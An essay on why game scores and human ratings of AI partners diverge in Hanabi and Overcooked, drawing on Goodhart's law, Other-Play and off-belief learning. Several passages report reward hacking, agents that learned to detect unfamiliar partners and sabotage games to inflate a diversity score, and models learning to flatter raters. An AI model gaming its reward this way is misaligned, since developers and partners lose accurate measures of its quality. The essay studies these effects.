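# When game score and perceived quality diverge in AI partners for people

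## Cooperative games, scores and ratings

In a cooperative game all the players share one score, and researchers use such games to study how well AI agents work with people. They judge an agent by its team's score or by its perceived quality, meaning how good a partner people think it is. These measures can diverge. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play the card game Hanabi with two AI partners (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, to Other-Play, which was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

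A score–rating gap occurs when agents rank differently by score than by perceived quality, or when they differ on one measure but not the other. The two measures can also agree. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents with 73 people in the cooking game Overcooked. The highest-scoring agent also came out best on adapting to its partner, and people found it the least frustrating and the least in the way. Telling when the two measures diverge requires knowing what goes into a score and what questions people answer when they rate a partner.

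### Hanabi and Overcooked

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards facing outward, and so sees the partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5. They start with eight hint tokens and three bomb tokens. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one hint token and points out every card of one colour, or of one number, in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or playing a 5 regains a hint token. If a player plays a card that does not fit its pile, the team loses a bomb token. The game ends when all the piles are complete, when the team loses its third bomb token, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25, though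 some shuffles make that impossible.

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version, in which two cooks move around a small grid and try to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. At every timestep, a cook steps in one of four directions, stands still or presses "interact", which does whatever the tile in front allows.

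Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, most of which make coordination awkward in a particular way. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around it. Zhang and colleagues put the number of Overcooked papers on coordination with new partners at over 700. Raw scores are not comparable across these papers, because Carroll and colleagues counted reward over 400 timesteps and Zhang and colleagues over 200, while McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave 1 point per dish instead of 20.

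### Expected return

Both games can be modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the game is in some state, which in Hanabi consists of both hands, the piles, the tokens and the order of the remaining deck. Each player receives an observation, which is whatever that player can see of the state, and chooses an action. In Overcooked both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the observation is the same as the state. The players' actions together determine how likely each next state is, and all players receive the same reward. A policy is a player's complete way of playing, which gives the probability of each possible next action for every history of observations and actions.

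The expected return of a pair of policies is the total reward the pair collects on average:

J(agent, partner) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the randomness in the game (the shuffle) and in the policies. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, J is the average final score.

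In a cooperative game, an agent has a score only with a particular partner, and that partner's mistakes can lower it sharply. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two toy games. In the competitive one, an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, an agent that counts on its partner's best move expects 8 points and gets 1 when the partner blunders.

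J also has no term for how the partner perceived the game. Two agents can have the same J with the same person even if the person could follow only one agent's moves.

### Self-play, cross-play and play with people

Since J depends on the partner, any single score for an agent is an average over some choice of partners. Researchers usually train the same method S times from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training), pair every resulting agent with itself and with every other, and record the J values in a square table. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out this procedure in formulas.

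| Average | Partner | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of the agent | Mean of the S values on the diagonal, J(agent i, agent i) |
| Cross-play | An agent from another training run | Mean of the S(S − 1) values off the diagonal, J(agent i, agent j) |
| Play with people | A human participant | Mean of J(agent, person) over the participants |

An agent can score perfectly in self-play but poorly in cross-play, where its partner comes from a separate training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without consulting each other, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play training leads an agent to choose one of the nine, and it scores a perfect 1 with its copy. But which of the nine it chooses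 varies by chance between training runs, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for a cross-play score of about 0.11. Two agents that both choose the 0.9-point lever score 0.9 every time.

The same thing happens in Hanabi on a larger scale. Agents trained with a method called SAD averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The agents in each training run had developed their own conventions, shared habits that give an action a meaning the rules do not give it. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

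Good cross-play does not guarantee good play with people either. Hu and colleagues tested a stronger self-play bot that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only by seed. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with it and averaged 9.15. The same people averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play bot, whose training discourages arbitrary conventions. Hu's group treats cross-play as an easily measured proxy for play with people. It seems best to use it as a screen, because agents that do badly in cross-play will probably do badly with people, but a good cross-play score is much weaker evidence that an agent will do well with them.

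Those human averages also depend on the scoring rule. Hu and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing the third bomb token, but Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, score such a game as 0. People lost all their bomb tokens in 85% of games with the self-play bot and 45% of games with Other-Play. Under the stricter rule, the averages could not have exceeded 3.75 and 13.75, even if every other game had been perfect.

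Zero-shot coordination is the skill of working with a new partner without practice together or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for agents whose separate designers agree on a training method but not on a strategy, and which then meet for the first time. Dizdarević and colleagues keep that sense and use "ad hoc teamplay" for the wider case, where the partner may come from anywhere and may be a person. Many others, including Zhang and colleagues, also use "zero-shot coordination" for working with people, and the term has that wider sense here.

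Strictly, a fair test would need several teams to write the same method from scratch, but hardly anyone does this because changing the seed takes far less work. Wolski and colleagues checked whether changing the seed is an adequate substitute by varying the code behind Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game. Agents from the same version of the code averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference, at least for this method and game. The researchers warn about small samples, since three of the eight seeds in one version were weak. In a full table of pairings, at least one of those three would appear in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal entries.

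The formula treats the partner as a fixed policy, which suits a table of agents but not people, who learn as they play. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, whichever agent came first. An average over human games therefore depends on how many games each person played and whether the experimenters varied the order of the agents.

### Ratings and preferences

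A game produces its score automatically. Perceived quality has to come from people, and the answer depends a good deal on how one asks.

The most common tool is an agreement rating on a numbered scale, or Likert scale. After each game, Siu and colleagues showed participants twelve statements, in random order, to mark from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They included "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I feel comfortable playing with this agent". Some statements are negative, such as "I do not trust the agent", so a high mark counts against the agent. The statements cover different qualities, including trust, comfort and legibility, which is how easily a partner can infer an agent's intention from its actions. An agent can do well on one and badly on another, so a claim that people "rated it higher" means little unless we know which statement they were marking. The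 length of the scale also matters, because a 4 is the midpoint of this scale but the second-highest mark on the five-point scale of Zhang and colleagues.

One weakness of ratings is that some people mark everything high and others never go above the middle. A pairwise comparison avoids this by asking which of two partners the person preferred. In McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, 59 people each made ten such comparisons. Each time, they played a 45-second round of Overcooked with one agent and another round in the same kitchen with a second agent, then said which partner they preferred. This question is easy to answer, but the answer doesn't show how strong the preference is, so a slight leaning and a deep dislike count the same. It also doesn't show whether either partner was any good. Siu and colleagues used a compromise at the end of their sessions, a seven-point scale from "strongly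 prefer first agent" to "strongly prefer second agent". Their participants did not know which agent was which.

All of these answers are stated preferences, which are what people say when asked which partner they prefer. The experimenters had already decided who would play with whom, so praising an agent did not commit a participant to playing with it again. A revealed preference is what people choose when the choice has consequences. An experimenter could measure this by, for instance, offering participants a last paid round and letting them play it with the agent or alone.

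A revealed preference can reflect more than how much someone likes a partner. Someone who earns money per point may well stay with an irritating partner that scores well, and the choice then reflects the pay more than their opinion of the partner. If the same person gives up money to avoid the agent, that is stronger evidence of dislike than a low mark on a questionnaire. Studies should therefore report the payment scheme alongside any revealed preference, much as they should report the rule about the third bomb token alongside a Hanabi average.

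### Goodhart's law

The worry that a score might stop tracking what people value once agents train on it has an older parallel in monetary policy. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, describes how he estimated around 1970 how much money the British public would want to hold, given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank cited this as a reason to drop its direct limits on bank lending, since it could apparently control the money supply through interest rates alone. The relation broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, lending and the broad money supply grew far more than it had implied.

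He thinks the new policy changed how banks behaved. Once they were free to compete, they offered much higher interest on deposits, and money flowed in quickly. He also noticed that similar relations broke down in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. At a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, he generalized this in what he calls a "jocular footnote", which said that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government tries to use it for control.

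The version most people quote is later and broader, and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since plenty of targets stay informative. A more careful statement is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for as optimisation pressure grows, that is, as training or selection pushes the measure up harder.

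Goodhart's law can apply to AI partners at two points. Developers who want a good partner for people often train on the self-play score as a proxy for the score with people, which is itself a proxy for being a partner people value. The first proxy failed for the self-play bot of Hu and colleagues, which scored 24 points with itself and 9 with the board game club. The experiment of Siu and colleagues bears on the second proxy, where the case for Goodhart's law is weaker. SmartBot and Other-Play were developed in almost entirely different ways, so the preference for SmartBot cannot by itself show that training for score made Other-Play less pleasant to play with.

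## How optimising a score can lower what a partner values

Training on the score is only one possible reason people might prefer SmartBot to a trained agent with similar results. Scores and ratings can diverge because the score omits something people value, because the agent earned its score with partners unlike people, or because people misjudge the agent. Developers need to know which of these applies, since reducing training on the score helps only if that training caused the problem.

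### Three sources of a gap

A score that counts cards or soups doesn't measure how the partner experienced the game, including whether they had anything useful to do. People may also have personal goals that the team's result doesn't record. In the team game used for *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), participants had individual goals besides the team's task, and the researchers asked how far the agent had helped with them.

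Leaving a quality out of the score does more harm when that quality competes with the score for time or effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things a person cares about. It gives conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves, from five assumptions, that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation does not cover. In Overcooked, a cook who waits to see where the partner is heading may deliver fewer soups, so a reward for soups alone discourages waiting. Other unrewarded qualities help the score. Keeping out of the partner's way speeds up the kitchen, which may be why people also found the top scorer in the experiment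 of Zhang and colleagues the least in the way.

An agent can also learn habits that work only with its training partners. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained the language model GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, in which two players chat about how to divide books, hats and balls and then submit private proposals. In the cooperative version, each player receives the sum of both players' points, or nothing if the proposals do not match. After ten rounds of self-play, the model reached a valid agreement in 91% of games with a copy of itself but only 64% of games with people. Training on records of human play should help, but according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), the resulting agents probably miss how people change their effort or strategy when they lose trust in a partner.

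Unfamiliar partners usually lower both the score with people and the ratings. When the scores with people are about equal, as they were for SmartBot and Other-Play, something else probably contributes to lower ratings, such as the effort of working out what a hint meant.

People's judgement can be wrong too. A Hanabi player may blame the agent for their own mistake, or fail to notice that a strange hint was the best available. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar mismatch in earlier research, where people hired to compare text summaries approved of some that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon's group closely trained its own raters, who then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Such training suits questions with a right answer, such as whether the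 agent played well, but not statements like "I feel comfortable playing with this agent", because nobody can judge that better than the person who played.

Not all of this is Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A score that leaves out something partners value, such as being easy to follow, is not enough, since a hand-written agent that nobody optimised can be just as hard to follow. It becomes a Goodhart effect if score and rating used to rise together and further training on the score ended that relationship. Similarly, poor play with people is a Goodhart effect only if the self-play score was once a reasonable guide to the score with people. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show why this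 condition is needed. If a developer trained an agent on the negative of the true reward, the true reward would fall, but its negative was never a proxy for it.

When people misjudge an AI partner, the error is in their rating, so it is not a Goodhart effect of training on the game score. Misjudgement can lead to a Goodhart effect when developers train on the ratings, as happens when language models learn to flatter.

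### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the candidate with the highest proxy also selects for lucky noise. For their Overcooked experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez trained each kind of agent from five random seeds and used the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent from some point in training. A top-scoring checkpoint probably owes some of its lead to luck and some to skills that people don't notice. It may still be a better partner than the average checkpoint, but probably by less than its score suggests.

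In the **extremal** variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A Hanabi bot that improves from 5 points to 15 has probably learned to give sensible hints and avoid risky plays, which would help any partner. A bot that reaches 24 may have gained the last few points through private conventions. Hu and colleagues found that with more complex networks, strategies differed more between training runs and cross-play scores dropped. This is hard to detect from the score alone, because runs with similar final scores can learn very different conventions, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and considers the extremal one harder to anticipate.

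In the causal case, someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks on a test. An Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) illustrates how this could happen with AI partners. Pairs of people had to work out shared strategies from scratch, and their scores rose over successive rounds as they did. The trained agent could do most of the work alone, and people who played with it had roughly constant scores, even though the number of dishes each partner delivered changed. A rising score was therefore a sign of growing coordination in human pairs, but a developer who raises the score by adding an agent that cooks well alone does not get that coordination.

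In the **adversarial** case, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes something close to it in shared games. A natural way to get agents with different conventions is to reward them for scoring well with their own copies and badly with each other. But agents trained this way learned to recognise when their partner was not a copy, and then sabotaged the game. They scored as diverse even though their normal play could be much the same. The proxy was a measure of diversity rather than the game score, and the agents had no purpose beyond their reward.

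It is often hard to tell from results alone which mechanism is at work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) predicts that causal effects would look much like regressional ones in its experiments on language models.

### Selecting by a noisy score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer has many agents, measures score and rating in standard deviations above the average, and finds that the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are linearly related) with correlation r. For an agent whose score is s,

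expected rating = r × s

The best of 100 agents by score will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation r between score and rating is 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, that agent's expected rating is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.5 if the agent were chosen by rating. The top scorer also has about a 30% chance of being rated below average.

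Still, selecting harder keeps raising the expected rating in this model, though the rating lags further and further behind the score. The best of 10,000 agents scores about 3.9 deviations above average and has an expected rating of about 0.8. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero, but the goal continues to improve.

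A benign outcome depends on large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then ask what happens to G as one keeps only candidates with higher and higher M. The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly large errors become improbable. If ξ follows a bell curve, the correlation between M and G among the top candidates fades extremely slowly. If instead G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, whose tail is thicker, then beyond some point raising M no longer improves G. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless. With a power-law distribution, whose tail is thicker still, G rises at first but eventually falls back to what a random choice would give, because the candidate with the highest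 M is probably the one with the largest error. This is a strong Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising does harm.

For thick-tailed errors, their rough rule is that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting no more strictly than the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 no more strictly than the top 14%. In the bell-curve case, by contrast, a correlation of 0.2 was enough to make the best of 10,000 a good choice. Game developers can't apply these results directly, since the proofs mostly concern unlimited selection and a Hanabi score can't exceed 25. But the results do show that developers need to know more than the correlation to judge how strictly they can safely select.

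El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to want whatever it has shown them, an effect the proxy underestimated. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. People who play repeatedly with an agent also adapt to it, so an evaluation that treats them as fixed might be wrong in a similar way. However, no experiment has shown that the errors in game scores have such thick tails.

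### When a higher score costs the partner something

An invented example shows how the value to a partner can fall even with no noise at all. Suppose an agent does a share a of the tasks in a cooking game and works faster than its partner. The score is

score = 6 + 4a

and the partner, who would like an even split, gets

value = score − 20(a − 0.5)²

| Agent's share of the tasks | Score | Value to the partner |
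|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

From 0.5 to 0.6, the score and the value both rise, because the partner enjoys the extra soup more than they mind the slightly uneven split. Beyond 0.6, the penalty for unevenness grows faster than the score. An agent trained only on the score will take every task, which raises the score to 10 and cuts the value to 5.

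A developer who first checked the correlation between score and value could easily miss this. If the available agents' shares of the work ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation would be about 0.6, three times the figure in the noisy example. Yet the partner would value the top scorer at 5, less than the average agent's 6.3. Testing only agents that do up to 60% of the work would be even more misleading, because value always rises with score in that range.

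In this example, the score is a good target up to a point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". Even with little information about the true reward, optimising some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. But a very capable agent optimising a similarly crude proxy causes a catastrophe.

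Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They used small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to far from it. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often Overcooked agents become worse partners, but it suggests that such drops don't need unusual conditions.

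Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't go further in that direction and has to slide along the face. This still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward. The closer the proxy is to the true reward, the less likely such a drop is.

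Something similar could plausibly happen in a shared kitchen. An agent that has just started training can deliver more soups by learning to cook and to stop blocking doorways, and its partner benefits from both. Once it has made the easy improvements, it may be able to deliver even more soups only by taking over its partner's tasks.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward can fall, given a limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. To use it for a game partner, a developer would first have to estimate the angle between the score and something as vague as being pleasant to play with.

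### Testing for a Goodhart effect

A Goodhart effect is a change caused by optimisation, so the most direct evidence would come from following one agent through training. Researchers could save checkpoints at regular intervals and have people play with each one and rate it, in random order and without knowing which was which. Ratings that first rose with the score and then fell as training on the score continued would be evidence of a Goodhart effect. Researchers would need several training runs to check that the pattern did not depend on one random seed.

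They should also record the agent's score with people at each checkpoint. If that score keeps rising while ratings fall, as in the invented example, it has stopped tracking perceived quality. If that score falls along with the ratings while the self-play score rises, the agent has probably become too specialised to its training partner. Retraining with more varied partners would then make sense, though it might do nothing in the first case.

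Comparing a few finished agents, such as SmartBot and Other-Play, can show that score and perceived quality diverge, but not that optimising the score lowered perceived quality, even if the agents come from the same research project. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used automated tasks to choose which seed to keep and when to stop training, then had people judge the chosen agents. This design can show whether automated scores predict human judgements across agents, but not whether people would have preferred an earlier checkpoint.

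Laidlaw and colleagues use a "base policy" as their baseline, meaning an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. For a game partner, the base policy could be an agent that imitates human players. People would rate both this agent and the one that developers then trained further on the score. This needs only two rounds of ratings, but it is a stricter test, because an agent's ratings could fall far below their peak and still exceed the imitator's.

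Another approach is to track the correlation between proxy and true reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, computes it over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 is a good sign, and a drift to 0 or below suggests a Goodhart effect. This would be expensive if the true reward were a human rating. A correlation near zero is also only a warning, because it occurs in the benign case too. Researchers would still have to check whether the ratings had fallen.

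No published study appears to have had people rate successive checkpoints of a game partner, but there is a clear precedent outside games for optimisation lowering perceived quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to predict which summaries people would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for a summarising model. They optimised several versions to different degrees and asked people to compare the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but people liked them less after heavy optimisation, and eventually the predicted preferences were negatively correlated with people's actual preferences.

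The nearest evidence from a game comes from Deal or No Deal. In each round of training, Liao and colleagues had the model play 500 games with itself and fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. People played with the model from every other round. In the cooperative game, their average score with it rose from 4.6 points before training to a peak of 11.6, then began to decline before the tenth round. These scores help show whether self-play prepares a model to play with people, but they don't measure whether people liked it. The researchers also started from a model that had already learned from games played by GPT-4. Its average score with people fell from 11.7 after the second round of self-play to 10.5 after the third, and its self-play score also fell, from 11.4 to 10.8. Because both scores fell, it looks more like training had stopped working than like it was raising the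 self-play score at the expense of the score with people.

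## Hanabi: agents that score well but are hard to read

To get a very high score in Hanabi, a pair needs hints that convey more than their literal meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hint that a card is green. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card".

Keen Hanabi players learn many conventions like this from one another. An agent trained by self-play develops its conventions with copies of itself, so nobody else knows them. As a result, an agent with a nearly perfect score can be a confusing partner.

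### How self-play produces a private convention

A simplified example shows how a colour hint could come to mean "discard your fifth card".

1. Early in training, both copies of the agent act almost at random. By chance, they give colour hints slightly more often when the partner's fifth card is useless, perhaps because the team has already played an identical card.
2. Now and then, the partner happens to discard its fifth card after a colour hint. This works out slightly better than discarding it at other times, so training makes the response more common.
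3. A colour hint has now become a way to get rid of a useless card, and the discard regains a hint token. Training therefore makes the agent give colour hints more often when the partner's fifth card is useless, and less often when it is valuable.
4. That makes the discard even safer. Steps 2 and 3 reinforce each other until any colour hint, whatever colour it names, means "discard your fifth card".

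Once the convention is in place, neither player can gain by dropping it alone. The partner would throw away good cards if only the hinter went back to literal colour hints, and the team would lose safe discards if only the partner stopped responding. The self-play score therefore gives the agent no reason to switch to a convention a person could follow. The rules don't link colour hints to the fifth card, so another training run might settle on "play your fifth card" instead.

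With a person, this causes mistakes whichever player gives the hint. When the agent hints blue, the person assumes the hint is about the blue cards and may play one that doesn't fit. When the person hints blue to protect a valuable card, the agent discards its fifth card, which may be the only 5 of its colour. The agent seems to ignore hints, although it responds to them quite consistently.

Researchers can partly recover such conventions from an agent's play. In their work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues had agents play 1,000 games with themselves and counted how often each hint led to each play or discard. Agents that scored badly together responded very differently to the same hints.

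### Scores with copies, other agents and people

Siu and colleagues collected two-player scores from earlier papers before choosing agents for their own experiment. The three scores below are all for versions of SAD, the self-play method whose agents failed badly in cross-play.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
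| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

In the auxiliary task, the network predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. This encourages it to rely on what the hints literally reveal, and cross-play scores improve greatly. The Other-Play agent in the table also trained on this task, and without it averaged only 18.3 in cross-play.

These cross-play figures leave out the worst of the twelve agents trained with each method. With all twelve included, Hu and colleagues report averages of 2.5, 17.7 and 22.1. The drop from 21.1 to 17.7 implies that the worst agent trained with the auxiliary task averaged about half a point when paired with the other eleven. The same calculation gives about 20 points for the worst Other-Play agent. A developer who trained one agent with the auxiliary task could therefore have ended up with one that hardly any other agent could play with, and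 probably would not have seen the problem in its self-play score.

The figures for people come from the board game club, where two people played each deck, one with each bot. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. That is good evidence that it beat the self-play bot, but not that it beat every earlier design. Siu and colleagues list two agents with hand-written rules, based on principles of human conversation, that averaged about 15 points with much larger groups of people. Because the test conditions differed, Other-Play's lead of less than a point over those agents is weak evidence that it is better.

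### Other-Play

Other-Play uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged. If red and blue swap places everywhere in Hanabi, the rules and scores stay the same. The five colours can trade places in 120 ways. Self-play looks for a policy π that maximises

J(π, π)

while Other-Play maximises

E[J(π, φ(π))]

Here φ is a randomly chosen relabelling, φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled, and E is the average over all 120 relabellings. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random colour scheme at the start of every game, so a card that one player sees as red may look blue to the other.

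Suppose the agent starts using red hints to mean "play your first card" and blue hints to mean "discard your first card". Its partner sees the colours shuffled differently in each game, so the code is useless and training removes it.

The convention in the numbered example can survive, however, because relabelling turns one colour hint into another and the convention treats all colour hints alike. Hu and colleagues found that an Other-Play agent trained without the auxiliary task used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Siu and colleagues cite this as a convention for discarding the fifth card, but the original paper describes playing it.

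Other-Play can't relabel card numbers, because the 1s must be played before the 2s. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with Other-Play tend to hint the number of a playable card, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. Hu and colleagues found that their agent used colour hints mostly to tell the partner to save a card, or to clarify a number hint that followed. They acknowledge that experienced players don't usually play this way, but consider the strategy easy to understand.

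Other-Play also assumes a lot about the partner. If both designers use it, neither can do better by switching to another method, but this holds only for partners built for the same setting. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalise that setting in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where the players share a learning algorithm but have no common labels for actions and observations. People do have common labels, such as the names of the card colours, and they haven't trained with Other-Play. In the retest by Wolski and colleagues, the method held up well across different versions of the code, but that test also paired Other-Play agents only with each other.

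### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. Training starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that moves at random. At each turn, the agent estimates the hidden cards as if π₀ had made every move so far. It then favours the action that would be best if everyone followed the new policy, π₁, from that point on. The value of a history h is

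V(h) = E[V₁(s)], with s drawn from B₀(h)

B₀(h) gives the probability of each possible state s after history h if π₀ had made all the past moves. V₁(s) is the expected return when all players follow π₁ from state s.

A random player has no reason for choosing one hint over another, so its partner can learn from a green hint only which cards are green. This stops the process in the numbered example at step 2. The training program draws imaginary hands that fit the literal hint, and in those hands the fifth card is no more likely to be useless than the hint itself implies. Discarding it therefore earns no extra reward, and the convention never starts. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because its partner will act on their literal content.

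Avoiding conventions can lower agents' scores with their own training partners, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with a toy game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, which uses no points but has no built-in meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents use the light and earn 10 points with their own partners. Pairs from different runs disagree about its meaning roughly half the time, and then they lose 10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points whether or not they trained together.

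In Hanabi, the convention-free agent averages 20.92 points in self-play, about three fewer than the best self-play agents, which average about 24. To recover those points, a developer can repeat the training with π₁ as the new starting policy. The resulting level 2 agent interprets moves as if a level 1 player had made them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it.

Hu and colleagues tested the levels with three other partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that uses number hints to mean "play", Color Bot is trained to favour colour hints, and Clone Bot is trained on records of human games to imitate the players.

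| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play's drop from 22.81 with Rank Bot to 4.05 with Color Bot shows how heavily it relied on number hints. Its agents play well together largely because they all learn to rely on those hints. With Clone Bot, the level 4 agent scored nearly twice as much as Other-Play, which suggests it would also do better with people. Games in these results score 0 when the team loses all its bomb tokens, so Other-Play's 8.55 with Clone Bot isn't comparable with its 15.8 at the board game club.

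Off-belief learning requires designers to agree on the starting policy and the number of levels. The agent also assumes that its partner will follow π₁ for the rest of the game, and it doesn't adjust when the partner does something else. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game. The proof that separate training runs reach the same policy covers only turn-based games. In a game like Overcooked, where both cooks act at once, designers would also have to agree on an artificial order of moves.

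### Conventions that people already share

Removing private conventions doesn't teach an agent the ones people use. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure how much players infer from hints beyond their literal content. For each card someone plays, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. If partners' choices conveyed nothing extra, the gap would be zero over many games. A partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap, so it isn't a pure measure of convention.

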